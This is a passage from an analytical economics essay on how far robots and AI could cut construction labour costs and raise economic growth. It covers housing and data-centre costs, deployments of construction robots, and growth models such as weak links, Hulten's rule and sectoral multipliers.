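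Data centres contain much more equipment. Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, puts electrical systems at 48 to 54 per cent of construction costs, cooling and other mechanical systems at 22 to 33 per cent, and the structure itself at only 9 to 14 per cent, according to ConstructConnect's *Data Center Construction Input Costs Rise Significantly*. These shares cover installation as well as equipment, so they don't show how much goes to labour.

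Cost estimates still give a rough limit on what automating site labour could save. Bank of America analysts estimate the full cost of a data centre at nearly $38 million per megawatt of capacity, including servers, according to the certification company AI CERTs. Hardware accounts for about two-thirds of that, leaving some $12.7 million for everything else. If site labour were half of this remainder, as in a house, eliminating its cost would save about 17 per cent of the full cost. A quarter seems more plausible for a building full of expensive switchgear, which would reduce the saving to about 8 per cent.

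Labour accounts for about 42 per cent of revenue across all construction, leaving out some subcontracted work, and this is the nearest guide to its share of the cost of a factory building. If site labour were free, the building might therefore cost two-fifths less. The percentage saving on a working factory would be smaller, because the owner would still have to buy the production machinery.

### What would limit building next?

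In expensive cities, the next limit on housing would probably be permission to build. Suppose a town allows 100 new houses a year, and 100 buyers are willing to pay $665,000. If labour becomes free, builders could make their usual profit at about $465,000. But the town still allows only 100 houses, so buyers still bid the price up to $665,000. Builders compete for the 100 plots, so landowners can charge about $200,000 more for each one, while the building workers lose their jobs and no extra houses are built.

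The history of American house prices fits this account. *Building Costs and House Prices* (Potter and Syverson, 2025) compares house prices with building costs in up to 178 cities. On one widely used index, national house prices have risen over 60 per cent more than building costs since 1975. Differences in the growth of building costs explained a modest part of the differences in house price growth between cities from 1975 to 2000, and almost none since then. The gap between prices and building costs is widest in places such as San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York, which have a reputation for building too little.

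This is compatible with the evidence that deportations reduced homebuilding. If a county limits the number of new homes, builders can't exceed that limit by adding machines, but they can fall short of it if they lose workers.

In cities where approval is easier, such as Houston, competing builders would pass more of the saving on to buyers and put up more houses. Materials would then make up about 43 per cent of the price. Potter sees little room to make them cheaper, because efficient factories already mass-produce lumber, drywall and concrete. Builders would also need more plots with roads and water connections, and more buyers who could get a mortgage. Even in these cities, prices have risen much faster than building costs over the past decade, so getting permission to build may be becoming a problem there too.

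Robots could finish a data centre's building sooner, but developers would still have to wait for grid connections and electrical equipment. The building would stand empty for longer unless manufacturers and power companies also sped up. Switchgear prices have already climbed 60 per cent, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*.

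## What work can construction machines do now?

Most construction robots do a single task, and someone has to set them up, watch them and finish the parts they can't reach. No machine on sale in 2026 comes close to making site labour free. Construction robots are also rare. *Construction Robotics Works Where Variation Ends* (Heiskanen, 2026) cites an estimate from the investment firm Zacua Ventures that on-site robotics made up less than 0.03 per cent of global construction spending in 2025. Zacua warns that this figure may be too high, because it relies on data from companies that sell the machines.

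A survey of contractors by the research firm BuiltWorlds (2026) suggests wider use. In it, 79 per cent said they had used robots on their sites to some degree, up from 29 per cent a year earlier, but 32 per cent had only tried one out. Most trials do not lead to regular use, according to Bricks & Bytes' *Why Most Robotics Pilots Die on the Jobsite*. Zacua and two other investors call this "innovation tourism", because some firms run a trial mainly so that an executive can claim to have tried robots.

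### What each kind of machine does

Digging suits automation because an excavator may repeat the same movements for days. Bedrock Robotics, a start-up founded by former staff of the robotaxi company Waymo, has autonomous excavators working for the US contractors Sundt and Zachry, according to Construction Dive (2026). In late 2025 people still supervised the machines as they loaded trucks. A Sundt manager said in a Bedrock announcement that using the machines freed skilled operators for more specialised work. Built Robotics has autonomous pile-drivers on building sites.

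There is less evidence on costs. Around 2021, graduate students at Stanford and the University of Lima compared ten robots with ordinary methods on real projects, using figures from the contractors and the robot companies. Costs fell by an average of 13 per cent, but four of the ten raised them. One of the four, a self-driving loader at a block of flats in Lima, cost 13 per cent more than a loader with a driver. It ran slowly for safety and still had its own operator.

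Layout robots use digital plans to mark where things should go. For a Danish project, students estimated that a wheeled robot could mark 600 points in 5.5 hours, compared with about 57 hours for a crew of two. The project needed only 267 points, less than half the number in the estimate.

Drilling robots make holes in ceilings for the fixings that hold up pipes and cables. A distributor in Singapore claims that its robots drill 150 to 300 holes a day, compared with 50 to 60 by hand, according to Southeast Asia Construction's *Robotics & automation in Spore* (2026). An operator has to confirm the target before the robot drills. For a health centre in Arizona, students calculated that a similar robot would cut labour from 1,840 hours to 437 but raise the total cost by about 6 per cent. The robot cost $15,000 a month to rent, and labour cost $30 an hour. On these figures, the robot would have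 broken even with labour at about $32 an hour, so a small difference in pay can decide whether a contractor saves money by using one.

Finishing robots plaster, sand or paint walls. One American drywall robot halved the time the job took, partly by shortening drying time. But it worked with a crew of five to seven people and saved only 8 per cent of the cost.

Robots have been laying bricks for years. SAM, an American machine, works beside a mason who does the corners and openings, according to the software vendor Projul's *Construction Robotics and Automation*. Fortune (2019) reported that SAM's maker had put its technology on 165 sites in three years, and that an Australian machine, Hadrian X, could build the walls of a house in a day with bricks 12 times the usual size. The bricklayers' union was uneasy about SAM but trained its members to use the machines. Monumental, which also makes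 bricklaying robots, raised $32 million from investors in July 2026, according to *He sold his last company to Palantir* (Lazarus, 2026).

Concrete printers build walls in layers. The New York company SQ4D printed a house with less than $6,000 of materials, according to BD+C's *50 companies delivering robotics in construction*. Robot Today's *Modular, Prefab & 3D Printing* reports that printing made a German housing project 30 per cent faster. Both figures come from the makers, and the $6,000 presumably covers little besides concrete. People still have to fit the roof, windows, wiring and plumbing.

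According to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots in the construction industry*, most construction automation happens in factories that make walls, floors and beams. Crews then lift the pieces into place and join them. McKinsey presents humanoids, general-purpose robots with roughly human bodies, as a future prospect for building sites. Public demonstrations have mostly shown them doing light household chores, often under remote control.

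### Singapore's programme

Public agencies in Singapore are promoting construction robots to reduce the industry's reliance on foreign workers, who make up almost four-fifths of its workforce. By July 2026 builders had used more than 25 types of robot on about 60 projects, up from virtually none in 2022 (Ng, 2026, *Turning to robots amid S’pore’s construction labour crunch*). Those projects made up only about 5 per cent of Singapore's larger ones.

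Much of the demand for construction robots in Singapore comes from the government. JTC, the state's industrial developer, has required robots in its construction tenders since late 2025. The Housing and Development Board (HDB), which builds public housing, plans to use them on 16 of the 31 projects it has put out to tender since the start of 2025. Autonomous excavators are still on trial at a test site.

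Claims about how much labour robots save vary widely. Edmund Ng, who runs a painting firm, has one worker oversee three robots and estimates that this replaces six people. In a two-year trial of a robot that skims and paints flats, HDB (2024) found a much smaller gain of up to 30 per cent in output per hour of labour. The contractor Expand Construction thinks its robots could reduce direct labour by 20 to 30 per cent. Another contractor, MCC Singapore, reports productivity gains of up to 20 per cent from floor-screeding and painting robots.

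A robot's speed is a poor guide to how much labour it saves. The Building and Construction Authority (BCA), which regulates the industry, estimates that a painting robot can replace up to 80 per cent of manual work and operates about 2.5 times as fast. If a flat takes ten hours to paint by hand, the robot does eight hours' worth in 3.2 hours while an operator watches, and a painter does the other two hours' worth by hand. Labour falls to 5.2 hours, so output per hour nearly doubles. A 30 per cent gain in output per hour would reduce labour only to 7.7 hours.

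The missing 2.5 hours are probably spent preparing rooms, moving the robot and waiting. Frank Mao, whose company Novabuild supplies plastering and painting robots, blames waiting and poor communication for 80 per cent of the problems, according to JTC's *Transforming Construction Sites in Singapore with Automation* (2026). People also do the edges and corners that his robots leave.

Southeast Asia Construction reports that BCA has used data from builders to estimate how long three kinds of robot take to pay for themselves. For levelling and grouting robots, BCA gives only the payback time with a government grant covering 50 to 70 per cent of the price. Dividing that time by the share the builder pays gives the payback time without a grant.

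| Robot | Speed compared with manual work | Payback with grant | Payback without grant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Concrete levelling | Up to 4 times | 0.3–0.5 years | About 1 year |
| Tile grouting | Up to 5 times | 1.1–1.8 years | About 3.6 years |
| Painting | About 2.5 times | 2–3 years | 6–7 years |

Painting robots are among the most common construction robots in Singapore, but they take the longest to pay for themselves, at six to seven years. Since they cost between S$80,000 and S$180,000, that implies a saving of only about S$11,000 to S$30,000 a year. The saving is probably small because migrant labour is cheap, so the same robot might make more sense where painters earn more.

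Builders complain about the risk as well as the price. Andy Lu, of the Singapore Contractors Association, says firms hesitate to spend S$100,000 on a robot because some robots are "not proven". Von Lee, the founder of Expand Construction, warns that grant money may take two to three years to arrive. The government has responded with a scheme that pays up to half the cost of robots that suppliers lease to builders, according to BCA's *Singapore accelerates innovation and technology adoption to drive productivity*. Fabrica AI, which makes a grouting robot, offers to charge for the finished work rather than the robot, so builders don't have to worry about breakdowns.

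MCC Singapore tried and failed to replace workers altogether with a fully autonomous concrete-levelling robot, which it imported in 2023 or 2024. The robot's software needed frequent changes as the site changed, technical support had to come from overseas, and few local engineers understood all three of construction, programming and robotics. "I think we paid a very heavy price," the firm's planning director, Chua Chia Chiang, told an industry panel, according to JTC. The firm switched to simpler robots that workers control. One lifts lightweight concrete wall panels into place, and a joint study with two public agencies found that it raised output per worker by 30 per cent.

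### Why building sites are harder than factories

In a factory, engineers can bolt a robot to the floor and bring each part to it in the same position. On a building site, the robot has to move to the work, and its surroundings change daily. Xu Xuping, who runs a Singapore contractor, describes a "precision gap" between robots that need exact conditions and sites that don't provide them, according to Southeast Asia Construction's *How robotics and automation will redefine Singapore’s construction sector* (2026). He adds that even getting a robot into a crowded lift is difficult.

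The Stanford and Lima students found similar problems with a robot that ties reinforcing bars. It could replace 72 per cent of the work that made people bend over on a Louisiana bridge, but only 33 per cent in a Swiss data centre, where columns and a more complex pattern of bars got in its way. The robot also had to wait for another crew to lay the bars, so it would have worked only one or two days a week on the bridge.

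This is worse on small jobs, because the same robot needs a deck of at least 900 square metres and can take four hours to set up. An American homebuilder with a few houses on each site would struggle to keep such a machine in use.

Safety rules and liability are unsettled too. Hajime Onojima, of the Japanese contractor Obayashi, says it is unclear which checks are enough before a firm uses a robot. A contractor may therefore be unsure whether it has done enough to defend itself against liability after an accident. Researchers are still using computer models to estimate how hard a robot can hit a worker without causing injury, according to CDC's *Transforming Construction*. In Singapore, builders needed special exemptions to run hoists without an operator.

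### Have firms that use AI cut staff?

Few construction firms say that AI has led them to cut jobs. Loria (2026) reports in *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* that 11 per cent of North American respondents to a survey by the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group (BRG) had reduced headcount because of AI, while 18 per cent had added staff in some areas. Far more had reorganised teams (46 per cent) or retrained employees (38 per cent). These are percentages of respondents rather than of jobs, so the total number of jobs may have risen or fallen. Only 15 per cent had fully integrated AI, and BRG's *Construction Firms Are Investing Millions in AI* (2026) describes the returns as unclear.

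The *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026) from the Associated General Contractors of America (AGC) attributes the past year's wider staff cuts to market conditions. Contractors expect AI to matter most in estimating, reviewing documents and scheduling. The surveys therefore mostly concern office work and are weak evidence about what capable robots would do to site crews.

### What human-level AI might change

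Better software could remove some of the obstacles that defeated MCC's levelling robot. The researcher Damon Binder has estimated how much work would still need a capable body if AI could do everything a person can do remotely.

Binder imagines an economy devoted to making more robots and computer chips, along with the factories, mines and power stations they require. He uses US input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out which industries and occupations this economy would need. He then splits each occupation into activities with O*NET, a US database of what workers do, and weights each activity by the number of people who perform it.

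More than half of the tasks would disappear or need no physical body. Driving vehicles and operating other machines make up another 6 per cent, and reading instruments or inspecting things makes up 8 per cent. The remaining 33 per cent need movement and dexterity. This manual work consists of factory work (about 16 per cent of all tasks), outdoor field work (about 11 per cent), and maintenance and repair (about 6 per cent).

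Binder's figures describe an imaginary economy with little need for new homes, so they apply only loosely to today's builders. He also seems to count tasks instead of hours. Suppose a bricklayer spends seven hours a day laying bricks and one hour reading drawings and ordering materials. If the database lists these as three activities, only a third of the job counts as manual, even though laying bricks takes seven-eighths of the day.

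The result depends heavily on the assumption of human-level AI. Binder treats operating a crane as easy to automate because an AI with a person's ability to learn could learn to do it. He also thinks laying pipes and bolting steel are coarse enough work for machines. He expects fitting out a building's interior to be harder, but he hasn't assessed construction tasks one by one.

### Do robots need a sense of touch?

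Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built humanoids since the 1990s, thinks today's humanoids won't learn to use their hands well. Companies such as Tesla and Figure train them on videos of people working, but Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that video leaves out touch, which people rely on constantly. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure. In a Swedish laboratory, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it, and four times as long after researchers numbed her fingertips.

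Brooks accepts that machine learning has worked very well for speech, images and text. But he says engineers already knew how to record and transmit those without losing the information people need, and they have no comparable technology for touch. He expects it will be more than ten years before anyone can profitably use humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity.

Binder agrees that robot hands are worse than human hands but thinks most jobs don't need hands that good. People farm, weld and work in construction with hook prostheses, which have almost no sense of touch. A robot can have a welding torch fixed to its arm, so it doesn't have to grip one. Designers can also change the work. For example, a factory can assemble and test a whole power room so that crews only have to install it.

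The match experiment gives some support to both. The woman was much slower with numb fingertips, but she still lit the match. A robot that took four times as long as a person could still produce three-quarters of a worker's daily output if it ran for 24 hours instead of eight, although many building sites can't operate all night.

More recent evidence counts against Brooks's pessimism. He cited 15 everyday tasks that his colleague Benjie Holson proposed as a test for humanoids, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within months, robots from the company Physical Intelligence had done most of them with simple grippers. Holson has since set harder tasks that robots have not yet done.

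Binder expects robots to struggle longest with floppy materials such as cable, and with connections that people make by feel inside cabinets or behind other parts. Electricians do a lot of both. According to AGC, contractors report trouble hiring electricians more often than any other craft workers, and 81 per cent of firms with electrician openings find them hard to fill. If Binder is right, robots could build and paint many more walls while wiring remained the bottleneck.

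## What does the whole economy gain when one bottleneck is removed?

British cotton makers had a similar problem in the eighteenth century, when each machine that sped up one step made another step the bottleneck. Making cloth took two main steps, spinning cotton into yarn and weaving the yarn into cloth. One weaver could use up the yarn of several spinners. In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver work faster. As it spread among cotton weavers over the next few decades, yarn became scarce, and weavers sometimes had to stop until they could find more.

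Inventors then improved spinning. James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny in the 1760s, Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, and Samuel Crompton finished his spinning mule in 1779. Yarn was now plentiful and weavers were scarce. The number of handloom weavers peaked at 240,000, according to a summary of research by Acemoglu and Johnson in the online catalogue Empirical Economics of AI. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, but mills didn't adopt power looms widely until decades later, and the handloom weavers then lost their trade.

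The real history was less tidy. Lewis Paul, for instance, patented a spinning machine in 1738, before most cotton weavers had Kay's shuttle. Still, the sequence helps explain why cotton output grew so much. The shuttle alone could raise output only until weavers ran short of yarn. That shortage made spinning machines more valuable, and cheap yarn then made power looms more valuable.

Machines took over spinning and weaving, which made up much of the work of producing cloth. But construction is only a small part of an economy's work, so even automating it completely would leave most other work unchanged.

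### How much can one task add?

The idea of weak links goes back to the economist Michael Kremer, who named his 1993 "O-ring" theory after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, write the idea as a production function, a formula that turns the amount of each task into total output. With only two tasks, building and everything else, it is:

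Output = [a × B^p + (1 − a) × R^p]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ

B is the amount of building, R is the amount of everything else, a is the weight of building, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. When σ is 0.5, p is −1 and the formula becomes much simpler:

1/Output = a/B + (1 − a)/R

Suppose B and R both start at 100, so output is 100 too. Let a be 0.045, because construction's share of US GDP is a little under 4.5 per cent. Output rises to 102.3 if the amount of building doubles, and to 104.2 if building rises tenfold. If building becomes unlimited, the term a/B disappears and output is 100/0.955, or 104.7. So at this elasticity, making a task with cost share s infinitely productive multiplies output by 1/(1 − s).

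The gain is small because a country can't save much more on building than it already spends. A gain of 4.7 per cent would be worth about $1.5 trillion a year to the United States, slightly more than its construction industry earns now. To reach it, the industry would need free labour and equipment and would have to make no profit. Free labour alone would add a little under 4 per cent, because labour receives about four-fifths of construction's value added, on Goolsbee and Syverson's figures.

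For other values of the elasticity σ, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ). The middle column of the table applies this formula to construction.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if everything else stays the same | Gain if freed workers and equipment are equally productive elsewhere |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 9.6% |
| 0.75 | 14.8% | 20.2% |

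At an elasticity of substitution of one, the gain is infinite, because enough building could then make up for a lack of anything else. This is hard to believe, since more warehouses can't make up for a lack of food.

The last column matters because Jones and Tonetti's formula holds the output of everything else fixed, so it leaves out anything that former building workers produce in their next jobs. If all the workers and equipment moved to other work and were as productive there as before, output of everything else would grow by another 4.7 per cent. At low elasticities, most of the gain comes from this move. In the example of the building crew, the three surplus bricklayers added nothing to output while they had no other work. Similarly, the national gain depends partly on whether displaced workers find jobs and how productive they are in them.

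Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. They base it on studies of how readily capital and labour replace each other, including a review of earlier estimates that arrived at 0.3. Other recent studies give values between 0.4 and 0.7. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these capital-labour estimates, because firms can also replace labour with capital by automating a task.

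None of this measures the elasticity, meaning how well an economy can do without buildings. It is probably higher over twenty years than over one, because firms short of offices can let people work from home and families can get used to smaller flats. If the elasticity were 0.75 instead of 0.3, the gain in the middle column would be seven times as large.

The gain also depends on the bottleneck's cost share. Jones told Stanford alumni in May 2026 that an infinite supply of software would make the country only 2 per cent richer, because software is about 2 per cent of GDP. If AI did all the cognitive work that now earns a third of GDP, and did it with infinite productivity, the formula gives a gain of 19 per cent at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50 per cent at 0.5.

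Jones may have since become more pessimistic about substitution. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes his newer calculation, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP again rises by only 19 per cent. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2, the value Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) attributes to him.

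### Why an improving sector takes a smaller share of spending

Economists estimate the effect of small improvements with a rule that Charles Hulten published in 1978, in which the percentage gain in GDP equals the percentage gain in a sector's productivity times the sector's share of GDP. If construction gets 1 per cent more value added from the same labour and equipment, US GDP rises by about 0.045 per cent, or $14 billion a year.

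If the builder also saves materials, the right weight becomes the sector's sales divided by GDP, as Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues (2022) explain in *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*. US construction spending is about 7 per cent of GDP, so getting 1 per cent more building from the same labour, equipment and materials would add about 0.07 per cent to GDP.

Hulten's rule is useful because it can be used without knowing the elasticity of substitution, but it becomes less accurate as the improvement gets larger. If the amount of building doubled, the rule would give a gain of 4.5 per cent, while the weak-links formula would give 2.3 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5.

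The difference arises because construction's share of spending shrinks as the industry improves. At an elasticity of 0.5, the price of building has to fall by about three-quarters, relative to other prices, before customers buy twice as much. Twice the quantity at a quarter of the price costs half as much, so the share falls from 4.5 to 2.3 per cent. The next 1 per cent improvement then adds only half as much to GDP as the first one did.

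The other side of this is Baumol's cost disease. In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as when it was written. The players' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they will leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. Teaching and nursing have much the same problem.

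As fast-improving goods become cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to sectors that improve more slowly. If half of spending goes on goods whose productivity grows by 4 per cent a year, and half on services that never improve, Hulten's rule gives overall productivity growth of 2 per cent a year. Once goods account for a fifth of spending, the same 4 per cent growth raises overall productivity by just 0.8 per cent a year.

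Research can suffer from the disease as well, if some steps in it are hard to improve, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

Successful automation would move construction from the sectors with slow productivity growth to those with fast growth. Buyers would benefit, but future economic growth would then depend less on construction and more on sectors such as care and teaching.

Something like this has already happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that information technology's share of US private business income rose from around 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent. Firms use much more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen so far that they spend a smaller share of their income on it.

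This supports an elasticity below one, though the 1990s fit less well. Computing was getting cheaper then too, yet its share of spending rose, presumably because firms kept finding new tasks for computers. If building became cheaper, people might also find new uses for it for a while before its share began to fall.

### Why construction counts for more than its share

Hulten's rule treats a warehouse much like a haircut, even though a warehouse, unlike a haircut, helps other firms produce for decades. If warehouses, factories and power stations get cheaper, firms build more of them and produce more. Some of that extra output then goes into more buildings and machines.

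Foerster and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by dividing the US private economy into 16 sectors. Construction and durable goods, which include machinery, vehicles and computers, make close to 80 per cent of the capital that almost every sector uses. The economists used official tables of what each sector buys from the others to calculate its sectoral multiplier, the long-run change in GDP growth caused by a one-point change in that sector's productivity growth.

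A simple version of their model has two sectors, one making consumer goods and the other making all the capital. Suppose capital earns a third of income in both sectors, the capital-goods sector produces a fifth of GDP, and annual productivity growth in that sector rises by 1 percentage point.

Output of capital goods grows 1 point faster, and eventually so does the amount of capital that firms own. Because capital earns a third of income, this raises output growth in both sectors by a third of a point. The faster growth in capital goods then increases capital growth again, which adds another ninth of a point, and so on. The additions shrink each time, and in total growth rises by 1.5 points for capital goods and 0.5 points for consumer goods. GDP growth therefore rises by (0.2 × 1.5) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.7 points, even though the sector that improved is only a fifth of the economy.

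In the full model, construction has a multiplier of 0.17, more than three times its average share of the economy, which was about 0.05 between 1950 and 2018. Durable goods have the largest multiplier, at 0.42. Professional and business services are second at 0.25, partly because makers of durable goods buy so many of them. The information sector has about the same share of the economy as construction, but its multiplier is only 0.08.

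Suppose machines raised construction's TFP growth to the average for the private economy and kept it there. Between 1950 and 2018, construction's TFP fell by an average of 0.23 per cent a year, while TFP in the whole private economy grew by 0.82 per cent a year, so construction's growth rate would rise by 1.05 percentage points. Multiplying that by 0.17 gives 0.18 points of extra GDP growth a year, which would make the economy about 5.5 per cent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise be. Using construction's share alone would give about 1.6 per cent.

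An extra 0.18 points is more than the tenth of a point a year that the Congressional Budget Office expects from AI. But this calculation assumes that construction keeps improving for thirty years. It also applies the long-run multiplier from the first year, although the extra buildings and machines would take time to accumulate.

A one-time improvement raises the level of income but not its growth rate. To calculate the gain, Foerster and colleagues divide construction's share of GDP by labour's share of income. With shares of 4.5 and 60 per cent, each 1 per cent gain in construction productivity adds 0.075 per cent to GDP. A robot that gave construction productivity a one-time boost of 10 per cent would therefore add 0.75 per cent, or about $230 billion a year.

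The growth multiplier would give 1.7 per cent for the same gain. The two results probably differ because they value the extra buildings differently. The buildings add a lot to GDP when valued at their old prices, but less when valued by the consumer goods they could be exchanged for, because buildings have become cheaper.

### Construction and the post-war slowdown

The multiplier also applies when a sector's productivity growth slows. In the US private economy, annual trend growth, which smooths out recessions and booms, fell by nearly 3 percentage points between 1950 and 2018. Foerster and colleagues attribute roughly 1 point of this to construction between 1950 and 1980. Trend growth in construction TFP was around 5 per cent a year in the 1950s and fell by almost 5 points over those three decades. With a multiplier of 0.17, that slowdown alone would have cut GDP growth by about 0.85 points.

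Construction's contribution hardly changed after 1980. The next large fall came from durable goods, which raised trend growth in the 1980s and 1990s but lowered it by almost 2 percentage points after 2000. Over the whole period, changes specific to individual sectors explain about three-quarters of the movement in trend growth.

This is probably the best evidence that construction can affect the economy far out of proportion to its size. If robots brought back the productivity growth of the 1950s, GDP growth would be 0.85 percentage points a year higher by the same calculation, for as long as the boom lasted.

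These results call for caution because long-run trends take decades to show up, so 69 years of data contain only eight independent pieces of information about them. The economists also used a 1997 table of capital purchases and left out foreign trade.

The disputed construction price index also affects the result, but perhaps not by much. A constant error of 0.5 points a year, Garcia and Molloy's upper limit, would affect the 1950s as much as the 1970s, so it would not change the measured slowdown. Even if the whole error appeared after 1970, correcting it would reduce construction's part in the slowdown by less than 0.1 points.

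More seriously, the model sets the elasticity of substitution at one, so construction's share of spending stays the same however cheap buildings become. If the true elasticity is nearer 0.3 or 0.5, both that share and the multiplier would shrink as the machines improved. The figure of 0.17 is reasonable for modest gains but probably too high for very large ones.

Hulten's rule and the multiplier could also understate the gains, because both assume competitive markets, in which the last house built is worth about what it cost. Robots can't change the rules that limit building in San Francisco, but one more house there would sell for much more than it cost to build, so it would add more to national income than either method implies.

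The same applies to a factory that has bought its machines but can't use them because the building is late. Every month saved is worth a month of the factory's profits, which may be far more than the builder earns in that time. This is the strongest case for the optimists' third link, but the gain comes only where slow building work causes the delay.

### How much past growth came from automation?

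Jones and Tonetti ask how much of America's past productivity growth came from moving tasks to machines, and find that, in one sense, none of it did.

Suppose bricklayers always cost $1 per brick, while a machine's cost per brick falls by 5 per cent a year and has just reached $1. A builder who switches to the machine today saves nothing at first. If the machine's cost keeps falling at that rate, it will be about 60 cents per brick in ten years, and the builder will then save about 40 cents on each one.

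Switching therefore matters because machines improve at a task faster than people do. Real firms sometimes wait too long, or adopt a machine that is already much cheaper than workers, and then the switch itself also brings a gain. But in Jones and Tonetti's account, firms switch when machines and workers cost about the same, which helps to explain why early trials of a new machine can look disappointing. The Singapore painting robots that take six or seven years to pay for themselves may be close to that point.

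The economists split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Total factor productivity in the US private business sector grew by 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that baseline growth, which covers people getting better at their tasks and any gains unrelated to automation, was at most −0.1 per cent a year. Capital received 35 per cent of income on average, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to account for the difference.

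Baseline growth can be negative even though workers are much better educated than in 1950, because official TFP figures already account for education. Jones and Tonetti also offer a thought experiment. They think a graduate today, without a computer, would probably not write essays or do matrix algebra much better than a graduate in 1950.

They then imagine that automation had stopped in 1950. Firms could still improve the machines used for tasks that were already automated, but they couldn't automate new ones. In the March 2026 draft of the study, this would have eliminated at least 87 per cent of TFP growth up to 2023. Productivity would have risen by about 12 per cent instead of about 140 per cent.

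The loss is so large because of weak links. As machines get better at a fixed list of tasks, those tasks become cheaper and take up a shrinking share of total spending. If the list had stayed fixed, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42 per cent. Further improvements in the machines would then have saved very little.

The same exercise gives smaller losses in most single industries, partly because the data for many of them start later. Stopping automation in 1987 would have eliminated at least 57 per cent of TFP growth by 2017 in car making and 50 per cent in retail. The figure for farming, where automation stops in 1950, is 28 per cent. The study doesn't cover construction.

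### Can a chatbot count automated tasks?

To make these calculations, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks machines performed in each decade. No official survey records this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which listed at least 100 essential tasks for each industry and estimated how far firms had automated each one at different dates. Its estimates imply that machines did about a third of tasks in private business as a whole in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

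The economists call this a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary. The method still has some flaws, such as the chatbot's printed instructions for the car industry, which refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task.

The result depends heavily on these estimates. If automation was really half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and stopping automation in 1950 might have barely slowed productivity growth. The elasticity matters too, but less. Changing it from 0.3 to 0.1 makes the minimum loss 57 per cent, while raising it to 0.5 makes the minimum loss 134 per cent, which means that productivity would have fallen without further automation.

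The figures are also still changing, which is another reason to find the mechanism more convincing than the 87 per cent. When Jones and Tonetti presented the work in February 2026, they attributed "around half" of past growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). The March draft includes a warning that its numbers may change again, and by May Jones had revised the accompanying simulations of future growth.

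It may even help explain why construction gained so little from machinery after the post-war boom. Perhaps builders kept buying better excavators and cranes but gave machines few new tasks. This explanation is only suggestive, because many other things changed in the same years. If it is right, better excavators won't raise productivity much now, and the larger gains would have to come from machines that take over work people still do by hand, such as wiring and plumbing.

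## Can the gains compound?

Growth compounds when extra output pays for machines, those machines produce more output, and the process repeats. This happens to some extent in every economy, but it normally slows down because the number of workers doesn't grow along with the number of machines.

### Why extra machines yield less and less

A standard formula for output is:

Y = K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and buildings), L is labour, and α is capital's share of income. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. When α is one-third, doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 per cent, since 2 to the power of one-third is 1.26.

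Suppose a country has 50 workers and 400 machines, so the formula gives an output of 100. Each year it invests 20 of that in new machines, while 5 per cent of the old ones, also 20, wear out, so the number of machines stays the same. If someone gave the country another 400 machines, output would rise to 126 and investment to 25, but 40 machines would now wear out each year. The stock would shrink until it returned to 400.

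Investing more has a level effect, meaning that it raises output but does not keep it growing. If the country invests 30 per cent of its output instead of 20, the stock of machines grows until new machines only replace those that wear out, and output levels off at about 122.

A one-time improvement in technology has a similar limit. If the same workers and machines produce 10 per cent more, some of the extra output buys more machines, but the total gain stops at 15 per cent. In general, an improvement that first multiplies output by g eventually multiplies it by g^(1/(1−α)).

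Automation raises α because income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of machines instead. The table shows how the brake weakens as α rises, assuming a constant workforce and the same 5 per cent rate of wear.

| Capital's share (α) | Gain from doubling capital alone | Eventual gain from a 10% improvement | Years to close half the gap (approx.) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/3 | 26% | 15% | 21 |
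| 1/2 | 41% | 21% | 28 |
| 3/4 | 68% | 46% | 55 |
| 9/10 | 87% | 159% | 139 |
| 1 | 100% | No limit | – |

When α reaches one, labour drops out of the formula and output is proportional to capital. Economists call this an "AK" model. Suppose the 400 machines could produce 100 a year without any workers, and the country invests 30. After replacing the 20 machines that wear out, it has 10 more than before, so capital and output both grow by 2.5 per cent. They keep growing at that rate every year because the newest machine adds as much as the first one did. Investing more, which raised output once by 22 per cent in the earlier example, now raises the growth rate permanently.

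A large level effect can look like faster growth while it is taking place. The 50 per cent gain from automating all cognitive work (at an elasticity of 0.5) would add about 5 percentage points a year to growth if it arrived over a decade. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti still described it as "only one-time level effect".

### Robots that build robots

In the boldest version of the compounding argument, production needs no human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies advanced AI, describes factories in which robots make more robots. The factories would do this together, with some making the machines that make the parts, so no single robot would need to copy itself.

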